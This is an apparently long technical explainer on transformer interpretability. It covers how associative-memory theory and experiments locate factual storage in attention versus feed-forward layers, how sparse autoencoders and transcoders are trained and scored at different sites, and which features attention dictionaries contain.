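Multiplying $W$ by a query $q$ gives a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. The memory returns the candidate whose value vector has the highest dot product with this mixture. ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, adds one such outer product to a feed-forward matrix.

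Suppose we want to store three capitals using keys with only two dimensions. Let the keys be $(1, 0)$ for France, $(0, 1)$ for Italy and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Spain, and let Paris, Rome and Madrid have value vectors at right angles to one another. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

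The France key gives scores of 1 for Paris, 0 for Rome and 0.6 for Madrid. The Italy key gives 0, 1 and 0.8, and the Spain key gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The correct capital scores highest each time, although Spain's key overlaps with the other two. The nonzero scores for wrong capitals are called cross-talk, the same interference that superposition causes among features.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many facts such a matrix can hold. If all keys are at right angles to each other, there is no cross-talk, but a $d \times d$ matrix holds only $d$ facts. If the keys and values are random unit vectors and each key has its own answer, the limit rises to roughly $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 1{,}000$, the limit rises from a thousand facts to something approaching a million.

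The matrix $W_{OV}$ of an attention head can serve as a memory of this kind. Because the head passes everything through only $d_h$ dimensions, it can hold about $d \times d_h$ facts, using $2dd_h$ parameters. A feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons can hold about $md$ facts, using $2md$ parameters. Its non-linear function helps by making the memory more selective, for example by squaring each similarity. In the example above, squaring lowers Madrid's score for the Italy key from 0.8 to 0.64 and leaves Rome's at 1. In this theory, then, neither layer type can store many more facts per parameter than the other.

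### Two places for the same facts

Nichani and colleagues designed an artificial recall task to compare the layer types on the same facts. Each input contains one subject and one relation at random positions among meaningless tokens, and the model must give the answer for that pair. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts to learn. The model has one attention layer with $H$ heads, optionally followed by a feed-forward layer. They proved that either layer can hold all the facts.

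When attention stores the facts, the $W_{OV}$ matrices map each subject and each relation to the sum of all its answers. "France" produces Paris and the French president, among others, and "capital" produces Paris, Rome, Madrid and every other capital. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. *Summing Up the Facts* found a similar additive pattern in the heads of a real model. The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires $Hd_h$ to be at least $S + R$, and $d$ to be at least as large as both $R$ and the number of possible answers to any one relation.

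When the feed-forward layer holds the facts, the attention heads only locate the subject and relation and pass on the sum of their embeddings. The feed-forward layer then maps this sum to the answer, which requires $md$ to be at least about $SR$, where $m$ is the layer's width. Attention still needs $Hd_h$ to be at least about $S + R$, because it has to filter out the meaningless tokens.

Nichani and colleagues also trained models on the task. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could exchange feed-forward parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, provided attention stayed large enough to do the filtering. The number of facts learned grew in proportion to total parameter count across models of many shapes. They took this as evidence that a model can store facts in both types of layer at once. They also proved that no model can do the task with far fewer parameters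 than these constructions use.

### Language models without feed-forward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked how much knowledge a language model can store, using models of up to half a billion parameters and data closer to real text. They generated English biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. They used a model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have learned, then divided that total by its number of parameters.

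Allen-Zhu and Li found that models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of depth and width, when the training text repeated each fact 1,000 times. The figure stayed the same when they removed every feed-forward layer. Attention weights can therefore store as much factual information per parameter as the usual mix of attention and feed-forward weights. But removing the feed-forward layers from a given model removes about two-thirds of the parameters in its blocks, so the model can store correspondingly less in total.

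With only 100 repetitions of each fact, a tenth of the number needed to reach full capacity, the standard model stored about 1 bit per parameter. Removing the feed-forward layers lowered this by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size made almost no difference. A fact repeated 100 times is fairly rare by the standards of web text, where Allen-Zhu and Li think the capital of the United States might appear a million times.

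### When neither layer holds the facts

A layer can be essential for recalling facts without storing them. Nichani and colleagues gave tokens fixed random embeddings, so the model had to store its facts in the layers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained the embeddings too and showed that the embeddings can store the facts instead.

In their construction, the embedding of each subject is divided into $R$ blocks, one per relation. The embedding of "France" would have a block for its capital, a block for its language and so on, each about $6 \log S$ numbers long. The layers only have to select the block that the prompt asks for. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that either layer type can do this in a one-layer transformer:

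- With a feed-forward selector, the model needs an embedding dimension of $d = 6R\log S + 1$ and a feed-forward network of width proportional to $R \log S$. The network has three layers, making it deeper than the usual kind, and uses ReLU to switch off the unwanted blocks.
- With attention only, it needs $R$ heads of width $d_h = 6\log S$, each just wide enough to carry one block, and a slightly larger embedding dimension of $d = 6R\log S + 6\log R + 1$.

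Because of the logarithms, doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions for each relation. The facts still take up space in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject, and the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. But the layers can stay small, and their weights contain no facts about any particular subject.

Training produced solutions of this kind. In these experiments, attention gave every token equal weight, so the feed-forward layer had to select the answer. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the model learned all the facts in 128 dimensions when its embeddings could change, but needed 512 when they were random and frozen. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained model, invented new facts and calculated subject embeddings that would encode them in the old format. The frozen feed-forward layer recalled many of the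 new facts without further training, so it must have learned a general way to select answers.

When models had too few dimensions, between 24 and 48, 78% to 84% of their errors were correct answers for a different relation of the same subject, as if the model had answered "French" when asked for the capital of France. Models with frozen embeddings made this mistake much less often at the same accuracy.

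This result complicates the storage claim. If we removed the feed-forward layer from such a model, recall would collapse, and we might conclude that the layer had stored the facts. A better test would be to replace the layer with one from a model trained on different facts but with the same embedding format.

Large models may do something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict a fact's answer from the model's vector at the end of the subject's name. For facts about people, the probes' mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first) rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. The middle layers therefore seem to add much of the information, as in the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. But this evidence is correlational and doesn't show which layer type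 later selects the answer.

### Why a stored fact may still be out of reach

When a feed-forward layer stores the facts, attention has to supply the query, and the query rarely matches a key exactly. Suppose the query for Italy in the three-country memory should be $(0, 1)$, but attention mixes in some of France and produces $(0.3, 0.7)$. The scores are then 0.3 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74$ for Madrid. Madrid scores highest, so the model gives the wrong capital even though the correct fact is still in the weights.

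Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, used this problem to work out what makes a feed-forward memory usable. (Hebbian is another name for memories built from outer products.) The margin of fact $i$ over a wrong answer $j$ is the difference between their scores. If $K$ measures the similarity of two keys, it is

$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i\; K(k_i,k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \ne i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t\; K(k_t,k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

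In the example, the signal for Rome over Madrid is 1 and the cross-talk from Spain is −0.8, which leaves a margin of only 0.2. A layer technically stores a set of facts as soon as every margin is above zero. For a feed-forward layer of their own design, with random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest margin among $F$ facts is at least

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

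where $C$ is a constant. The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to $F \log F$, which is the best rate that any model can achieve. A safe margin doesn't change the rate. By this formula, raising the guaranteed margin from zero to one half takes four times as many parameters, however many facts there are.

To test the need for a margin, they inserted feed-forward layers that already stored a set of facts into a block whose attention layer they had trained separately. Some of these feed-forward layers returned every fact correctly when queried with exact keys, but the block still made errors. The block became reliable only when the smallest margin was well above zero. The errors in the attention layer's queries also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the input.

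The amount of error a block can tolerate depends on the margin and also on how sharply the feed-forward layer's output changes with its input. For example, squaring the similarities in the three-country memory would raise Rome's margin for the exact Italy key to 0.36, but the bad query would still return Madrid because $0.74^2$ is greater than $0.7^2$. The theorem of Garcia and colleagues for whole blocks accounts for this sensitivity to the input.

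Garcia and colleagues also proved that almost any feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs, given the right measure of similarity. Like Geva and colleagues' key-value reading, this result follows from algebra and doesn't show that a trained layer contains facts. Garcia and colleagues edited facts in a one-layer model by replacing its whole feed-forward layer. When they changed 10% of the facts, their method scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing quality, against 0.550 for the best rival method. However, the original layer held the facts by design, because they had frozen it with the facts already in place and trained the rest of the model around it.

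### Which layer learns an association?

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) let training determine what each layer type stores. Their artificial task requires two kinds of prediction. A distributional association, also called a bigram, depends only on the last token, as when a model predicts "the" after "to". In-context reasoning, as they define it, combines several tokens that may be far apart.

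Each training sequence has 256 characters, with roughly the letter statistics of Shakespeare. One character is a trigger, and each sequence has its own randomly chosen target. Whenever the trigger occurs, the next character is the target half the time and a fixed generic token the other half. With "q" as the trigger, "e" as the target and "#" as the generic token, a sequence will contain both "qe" and "q#" and end with "q", and the model has to predict what comes next. It can learn "q#" as a bigram, because "#" follows "q" in every sequence, but it has to find "e" in the context, since the target changes from one sequence to the next.

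Chen and colleagues trained a two-block transformer on this task. The full model learned to predict the generic token about half the time, as it should. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The generic association was stored in that layer, and the rest of the model had learned to copy the target. The head in the second attention layer attended to places where the target had followed the trigger and ignored places where the generic token had followed it.

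This attention behaviour depends on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained a model on sequences without the generic token, and it attended to whatever came after the trigger. After further training on sequences that included the generic token, it attended only to the targets.

### The role of gradient noise

The model learned to predict the generic token within its first few training steps and to copy the target later. To explain why the feed-forward layer stored the bigram, Chen and colleagues analysed the first training step of a simpler model. In that model, one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer both contribute to the output, and all their weights start at zero.

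Let $\Delta$ be the score of the generic token minus the highest score of any other token, $\alpha$ the probability of the generic token after the trigger, and $N$ the number of ordinary tokens. The model takes one training step on $n$ sequences of length $T$, with learning rates $\eta_f$ for the feed-forward layer and $\eta_v$ for attention's value matrix. With high probability, and leaving out constants, the two layers contribute

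$$\Delta_{\text{ff}} = \eta_f\left[\alpha \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}\,\right], \qquad \Delta_{\text{attn}} \approx \eta_v\left[\frac{\alpha}{N} \pm \left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN} + \frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\log N}{n}} + \frac{\log N}{n}\right)\right]$$

The term after each ± is gradient noise, the error from estimating the right change to the weights from a limited sample. The feed-forward layer has a much stronger signal than attention does. Its input at the last position is the sum of the current and previous tokens' embeddings. The previous token varies, but the current token is always the trigger, because every sequence ends with it. The generic token is often the right answer, so the weight changes that link the trigger to it add up quickly. Attention starts by giving every position equal weight, so its value matrix receives an average of the whole sequence. The trigger is only about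 $1/N$ of that average, and the rest varies randomly.

With 65 ordinary tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, the signal is 0.5 for the feed-forward layer and less than 0.008 for attention. Multiplying attention's learning rate by $N$ would make the signals equal but would also multiply the noise. Attention would then need a number of sequences roughly proportional to $N$, while the feed-forward layer needs only a few.

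The matrices that determine the attention weights don't change in the first step, because the value matrix is still zero. Chen and colleagues showed that, once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic token, a later step makes attention give more weight to positions where the target followed the trigger. This part of the proof assumes unlimited data.

Their analysis also covers a model without feed-forward layers, where attention has to learn everything. The value matrix then stores both the copying rule and the generic association. The generic association goes into a separate direction, the one with the smallest singular value (which the matrix amplifies least), and the model predicts the target correctly once that direction is removed. They proved this for a version with two ordinary tokens. So attention can store the bigram, but it learns it more slowly than a feed-forward layer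 does.

Nichani and colleagues proved that attention can learn facts by gradient descent too, in a simplified model with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. Training eventually stores all the facts. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model learns the relations first. For example, if asked for the capital of France, it initially gives a random capital, and it later learns to take the country into account.

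The gradient argument covers associations with the last token, but most facts aren't of this kind. In "The capital of France is", the subject, "France", comes before the last token, so whatever a feed-forward layer learns about France can affect the answer only if attention moves information from "France" to the last token. The theorem doesn't show which layer learns faster in that case.

### Removing "the" from Pythia

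Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They used LASER, which replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest directions. They applied it to feed-forward matrices and compared the model's predictions before and after.

For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" only 0.079. After the truncation, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. At 14,000 training steps, the truncation raised the ratio of "Spain" to "the" from 0.16 to 11.3.

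They also tested 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the best answer is "Mary". On these sentences, the ratio of the correct name to "the" rose from 2.3 to 12.3. The order of learning also matched that in the artificial task. Pythia began to predict "the" with high probability after about 10 training steps, but started to prefer the correct name only after about 2,000.

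These results support the claim that feed-forward layers hold simple word associations, but not the claim that they hold facts. Chen and colleagues classify recalling a fact as in-context reasoning, because it combines a subject with a relation. The link between Madrid and Spain could still be in feed-forward weights, even though the model got better at naming Spain after losing part of them. LASER keeps the strongest directions and leaves other feed-forward layers untouched. Chen and colleagues truncated only feed-forward matrices in these tests, so the results tell us little about whether attention also contributes to predicting "the".

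The benefit was less consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the prompt contained one worked example, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the standard eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. These drops suggest that truncation removed more than unhelpful associations.

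### Swapping weights between training stages

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) combined weights from different stages of training, rather than removing weights as Chen and colleagues did. They trained one-layer models to memorise random sequences of 100 binary digits, which contain no patterns to exploit. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. By the end, the models had memorised the new sequences and forgotten the old ones.

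They then built a hybrid from the attention weights at the end of training and the feed-forward weights from just before the switch. If the old sequences had been stored only in attention, the hybrid should have performed at chance on them, which is 50% for binary digits. It did better than chance, so the early feed-forward weights must have kept some information about the old sequences that the late attention weights could still use.

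Nguyen and colleagues plot the hybrid's accuracy for models of different sizes, but they say only that it is above chance and give no percentage. They do not report the opposite hybrid, with early attention and late feed-forward weights. If that hybrid also beat chance on the old sequences, attention would have to be storing part of them. The experiment therefore shows that the feed-forward layer stores sequences, but it does not rule out that attention stores part of them too.

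Other tests suggest that attention was encoding which sequence the model had received. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models sequences they had never seen and trained a linear classifier to identify each one from the attention output. The classifier was more than 80% accurate early in training and kept improving. When it used the feed-forward output instead, its accuracy stayed well below 50% and later declined. Many heads attended to the same fixed positions whatever the sequence was, which would give the feed-forward layer a stable code for recognising it.

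Such a code can be reused, which may explain why the models memorised the second set of sequences faster than the first. Nguyen and colleagues also froze the attention weights at different points in training and trained only the feed-forward layer on new sequences. The feed-forward layer learned them better when the attention output made sequences easier to tell apart. This fits the view that attention provides an address and the feed-forward layer stores the content. However, the feed-forward part of these models had three layers, which gave it more capacity than usual.

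### A tendency of training

Only attention can compare positions, so the two layer types must differ in some of what they do. But facts don't have to be stored in feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues proved that attention can store them, and Allen-Zhu and Li showed the same by training models without feed-forward layers.

Training seems to favour feed-forward layers for some content. They learn bigrams sooner, and they help a model learn facts from fewer repetitions. Their larger share of the parameters would also give them most of the facts even if training filled every parameter equally. The tendency in training can vary between models, which would fit the finding of *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that factual associations were more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models.

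We know less about how strong the tendency is in large models. Most of the small models here have one layer, with attention before the feed-forward network, so they can't reproduce the route from early feed-forward layers to later attention heads that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. The facts they learn are also random, and the subjects are usually single tokens, whereas real facts are related to one another and real names often span several tokens. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use similar memories, and whether we could tell which layer type holds a particular fact.

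Comparing rare facts with common ones may be one way to look for the tendency in a large model. If Allen-Zhu and Li's repetition result carries over, rare facts should depend more on feed-forward weights than common ones do. The evidence from real models in Chen et al. and Ravfogel et al. can't confirm this because it doesn't separate facts by how often they occurred in training.

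## How are sparse autoencoders trained at different sites, and are their scores comparable?

To find out whether attention and feed-forward layers output different features, researchers train sparse autoencoders on both and compare the dictionaries of features they learn. They also publish scores for how well each dictionary reconstructs the model's activations. If attention dictionaries scored higher, the reason could be that attention outputs are made of simpler features, that the model depends less on its attention layers, or that the two dictionaries had different settings.

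### Five sites

Researchers have trained dictionaries at five main sites in a transformer block:

- The concatenated head outputs, before the output matrix $W_O$. Each of the $H$ heads produces $d_h$ numbers, and placing them end to end gives a vector of $Hd_h$ numbers. Every head has its own stretch of this vector, so a decoder direction shows which heads a feature comes from.
- The attention output, a vector of $d$ numbers after $W_O$. It is a sum over heads, so a dictionary here shows what the layer writes but not which head wrote it.
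- The feed-forward hidden activations, meaning the neuron activations $n_u$. A feature here is a pattern across neurons, and multiplying it by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the vector it writes.
- The feed-forward output, also a vector of $d$ numbers. A dictionary here does not show which neurons produced a feature.
- The residual stream, usually after a whole block. Both layer types write to it, so its dictionary mixes features from both.

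Kissane and colleagues trained their attention dictionaries on vectors taken before the output matrix. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, did the same for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter version, vectors at that site have 2,048 numbers, while those in the residual stream have 2,304, so directions from the two sites cannot be compared by dot product. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match features by finding, for each decoder direction at one site, the most similar direction at another, so to include attention they had to train new dictionaries on the attention output of every layer.

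To translate a direction $v$ from the earlier site to the later one, we can compute $vW_O$ and then apply the learned scaling that Gemma 2 uses on attention outputs. However, $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so two features at right angles before it may not be at right angles afterwards. The dictionary was also trained to minimise errors at the earlier site, where an error that $W_O$ will triple counts the same as an equally large one that it will remove. In many models, including GPT-2, $Hd_h$ equals $d$, so it is easy to compute similarities between untranslated directions from the two sites, but those similarities are meaningless.

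### Transcoders

A dictionary of feed-forward outputs shows what a layer produced but not what in its input led to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input $x$:

$$z_k(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)_k, \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b_d + \sum_k z_k(x)\, v_k$$

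$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{FFN}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_k z_k(x)$$

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder mainly in that it has to reproduce $\text{FFN}(x)$ rather than its own input. Each transcoder feature therefore links a pattern in the layer's input, given by row $e_k$ of $W_e$, to a vector $v_k$ in its output. At a single token position, feature $k$ contributes $z_k\,(v_k \cdot e_m)$ directly to feature $m$ in a later layer's transcoder. Only $z_k$ depends on the text, so the connection $v_k \cdot e_m$ is the same for every input.

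*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) adds a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to some of its transcoders to handle the linear part of the layer's computation. Features that pass through this term may not appear in the dictionary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders from cross-layer ones, whose features help predict the outputs of their own feed-forward layer and all later ones. A cross-layer feature is awkward to compare with an attention feature because it doesn't belong to any one layer.

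A transcoder imitates a layer's output but may not compute it the way the layer does. It may instead add little to the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

The evidence on whether transcoders are as accurate as sparse autoencoders is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than autoencoders with the same number of active features. They suggested possible reasons including the newer model design, differences in training and a mistake in one of the implementations. For comparing layer types, an autoencoder on the feed-forward output is more similar to an attention dictionary than a transcoder is, because both only have to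 reconstruct the vectors they receive.

### Open collections of dictionaries

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much as it took to train GPT-3. Most comparisons therefore rely on a few open collections.

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000, counting versions with different sparsity. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites: the concatenated head outputs, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Both models have dictionaries of about 16,000 features at all three sites. The 2B model also has a set with 65,000 features, and the 9B model has one with 131,000. Larger dictionaries, with up to a million features, exist only for the residual stream at selected layers.

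*Llama Scope* (2024) covers all 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, it has dictionaries for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders. Each of these four types comes in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, for a total of 256. According to Laptev and colleagues, the Llama Scope team trained them with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, and then converted them to JumpReLU. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses throughout, sets a feature to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold.

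In *Gemma Scope 2*, the most recent of the three, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at the same three sites, with targets of 10 and 100 active features per token. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of dictionaries. The model card recommends residual-stream dictionaries with 30 to 60 active features for most purposes. The attention dictionaries again use the vectors before $W_O$, so the problem of comparing directions remains.

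### L0 and loss recovered

Two scores appear in most of this work, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define both. L0 measures sparsity. It is the number of features with a nonzero activation, averaged over tokens:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

Loss recovered measures how well the model works when it has to use the dictionary's reconstructions. A language model's cross-entropy loss, written CE, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure this loss three times: with the original activations, with the reconstructions in their place, and with a vector of zeros in their place. Then

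$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always returns zeros scores 0%.

The denominator makes scores from different sites hard to compare. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Removing feed-forward layer A raises the loss to 3.50, while removing attention layer B raises it to only 2.60. With a dictionary in place of A's output the loss is 2.70, and with one in place of B's output it is 2.52. The scores are

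$$1 - \frac{0.20}{1.00} = 80\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 80\%$$

Both dictionaries recover 80% of the loss, but the first does ten times as much damage to the model as the second.

### Published scores by site

The same thing happens in real models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries at three sites in Gemma-7B, an earlier Google model with an original loss of 2.5426. The figures below are for layer 20 and come from gated autoencoders, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Each dictionary has 131,072 features, and their L0 is roughly similar.

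| Site | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in loss with zeros | Increase in loss with the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 28.0 | 98.5% | 17.0465 | 0.2505 |
| Feed-forward output | 24.4 | 87.8% | 0.1455 | 0.0177 |
| Head outputs before $W_O$ | 22.8 | 88.2% | 0.0300 | 0.0035 |

The residual-stream dictionary has the best score and does the most damage, about 70 times as much as the attention dictionary. The attention and feed-forward dictionaries have almost the same score, but the feed-forward one does five times as much damage.

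Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw increase in loss may be more informative when comparing sites. It shows how much harm each dictionary does, but a dictionary can do little harm simply because its layer matters little. In this model, replacing the attention activations with zeros raises the loss by only 0.0300, so an attention dictionary that captured nothing would score better on this measure than the residual-stream dictionary.

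Another measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions. It is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the site's average vector. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that this fraction was roughly comparable across sites, although residual-stream dictionaries consistently raised the loss more. They note that one layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output changes the stream only slightly. McDougall and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 3.

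Layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-2.8B allow a fairer comparison, because replacing the output of either layer type with zeros raises the loss by a similar amount, between 0.035 and 0.047. At layer 16, the attention dictionary recovered 87.2% of the loss and the feed-forward dictionary 78.4%, both with an L0 of about 39. At layer 12, the attention dictionary recovered 77.5% with an L0 of 40.5, while the feed-forward dictionary recovered 81.3% even with a lower L0 of 35.0. These results give no reason to think that one layer type is generally easier to break into features.

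Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked human raters whether 342 features from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B were interpretable, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between sites either. The study was small, and the raters knew which Gemma features came from attention.

Replacing activations with zeros can also be a bad baseline. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, one attention dictionary had an L0 of 0.0 and recovered 121% of the loss. With almost no active features, it returned little more than its constant offset, yet the model predicted the text better with this output than with its real activations. The team found that their text differed from Gemma's training data, and that replacing these activations with their average lowered the loss on that text.

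### What to match before comparing sites

Before reading anything into a difference between two sites, researchers need to match at least five things:

- Width. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same L0, and they often split one broad feature into several narrow ones. The million-feature dictionaries in Gemma Scope therefore have no fair counterpart for attention or feed-forward outputs.
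- Sparsity. Using the same penalty at each site isn't enough. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, standard autoencoders with identical penalties and learning rates had an L0 of 22.2 for the residual stream, 29.4 for the feed-forward output and 36.5 for attention. McDougall and colleagues avoid this by training towards a fixed L0. Even then, the residual stream may need more active features, because it carries the output of many layers.
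- Data. This includes the length of the texts. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of attention dictionaries rose over the first 100 tokens or so and then levelled off. The error of feed-forward dictionaries peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. They speculate that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while feed-forward layers do more local work, such as detecting short word sequences. Comparing dictionaries from different collections adds another mismatch, since Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary features, lists a public dataset called SlimPajama for Llama Scope, whereas Gemma Scope used text like Gemma's own training data.
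- Normalisation. The length of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between sites. Without rescaling, the same sparsity penalty would be severe at one site and negligible at another. Lieberum and colleagues divide the activations at each site by a constant so that their average squared length is one.
- Live features. A dictionary's stated width includes dead features. Two residual-stream dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-7B each had 196,608 features, but 99.9% were alive in one and 3.1% in the other, which leaves about 6,100. Attention dictionaries often have many dead features too, for reasons that may lie in the attention outputs themselves.

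Sparse autoencoders vary with the random seed used in training, so a comparison between sites also needs a baseline from different seeds at the same site. Gemma Scope 2 includes autoencoders trained with extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four selected layers of each model.

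## What features do dictionaries trained on attention outputs contain?

Kissane and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of attention dictionaries in 2024. They trained a dictionary for each layer of GPT-2 Small, one for a layer of Google's Gemma-2B, and one for the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. Each dictionary was trained on the layer's concatenated head outputs, before the output matrix $W_O$. They used one dictionary per layer instead of one per head because several heads might each write part of the same feature.

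### Tracing a feature to heads and source tokens

Each of the $H$ heads has its own part of a decoder direction at this site. Write $v_{k,h}$ for head $h$'s part of feature $k$. The head's share of the feature is

$$s_{k,h} = \frac{\lVert v_{k,h}\rVert_2}{\sum_{m=1}^{H}\lVert v_{k,m}\rVert_2}$$

In a layer with three heads, parts of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would give shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This calculation needs no text, but it is only a rough guide to what each head writes because it measures lengths before $W_O$ is applied, which may stretch one head's part and shrink another's.

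A second method breaks down a feature's activation on a particular prompt. Before the ReLU, the activation is the dot product of an encoder row with the concatenated head outputs (plus a constant), so it splits exactly into one term per head. If the attention weights are held fixed, each head's term splits further among the source tokens.

### How many of the features make sense?

The GPT-2 Small dictionaries averaged 3 to 21 active features per token, depending on the layer, and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss. The Gemma-2B dictionary had 90 active features and recovered 75%.

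To see whether people could interpret the features, two members of the team examined 30 randomly chosen live features from each dictionary. For each feature, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most, at weaker examples and at the tokens it promoted, and they accepted it only if they saw a clear pattern. In GPT-2 Small they accepted 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. In Gemma-2B they accepted 66%. With only 30 features per layer, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%. The figures show that attention outputs contain many interpretable features, but they are too imprecise to show much about which layers have more.

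### Three families and some others

Three families turned up in every model that Kissane and colleagues studied. One consists of induction features, like the one for "board".

Local context features are active for a short stretch of text with a clear end. One example is the feature for questions that begin with "Which". At least three heads contribute substantially to it. When the feature is strongly active, the word "Which" accounts for over 95% of the variance in what the heads contribute.

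High-level context features stay active for most of a text. A feature for texts about pets raises the scores of words such as "dog" and "canine" and gets its information from earlier words about pets. A single head can compute such a feature because it only has to attend to earlier words on the topic.

All three families carry information forward from earlier tokens. We would expect that of any attention layer, so what the dictionaries add is a description of which information the model has learned to carry. The team did not claim that the list was close to complete, and in GPT-2 Small they found several more families:

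- Duplicate-token features fire when the current token has already occurred.
- Successor features continue a sequence, for example by promoting "17" after "16".
- Name-mover features promote a name from earlier in the text.
- Suppression features lower the score of a token that has already appeared.
- N-gram features complete common phrases. One of them predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half".

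The feature that predicts "half" surprised the researchers. Predicting this word requires detecting both a number and the words after it, and they would have expected a feed-forward layer to combine the two.

### Testing the "board" feature

The team tested the "board" feature, which comes from GELU-2L, more thoroughly than any other. They wrote a simple rule that finds text of the form "X board ... X", where X is any token, and compared its matches with the feature's activations. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, but weak ones often didn't, partly because the rule missed looser cases of the same pattern.

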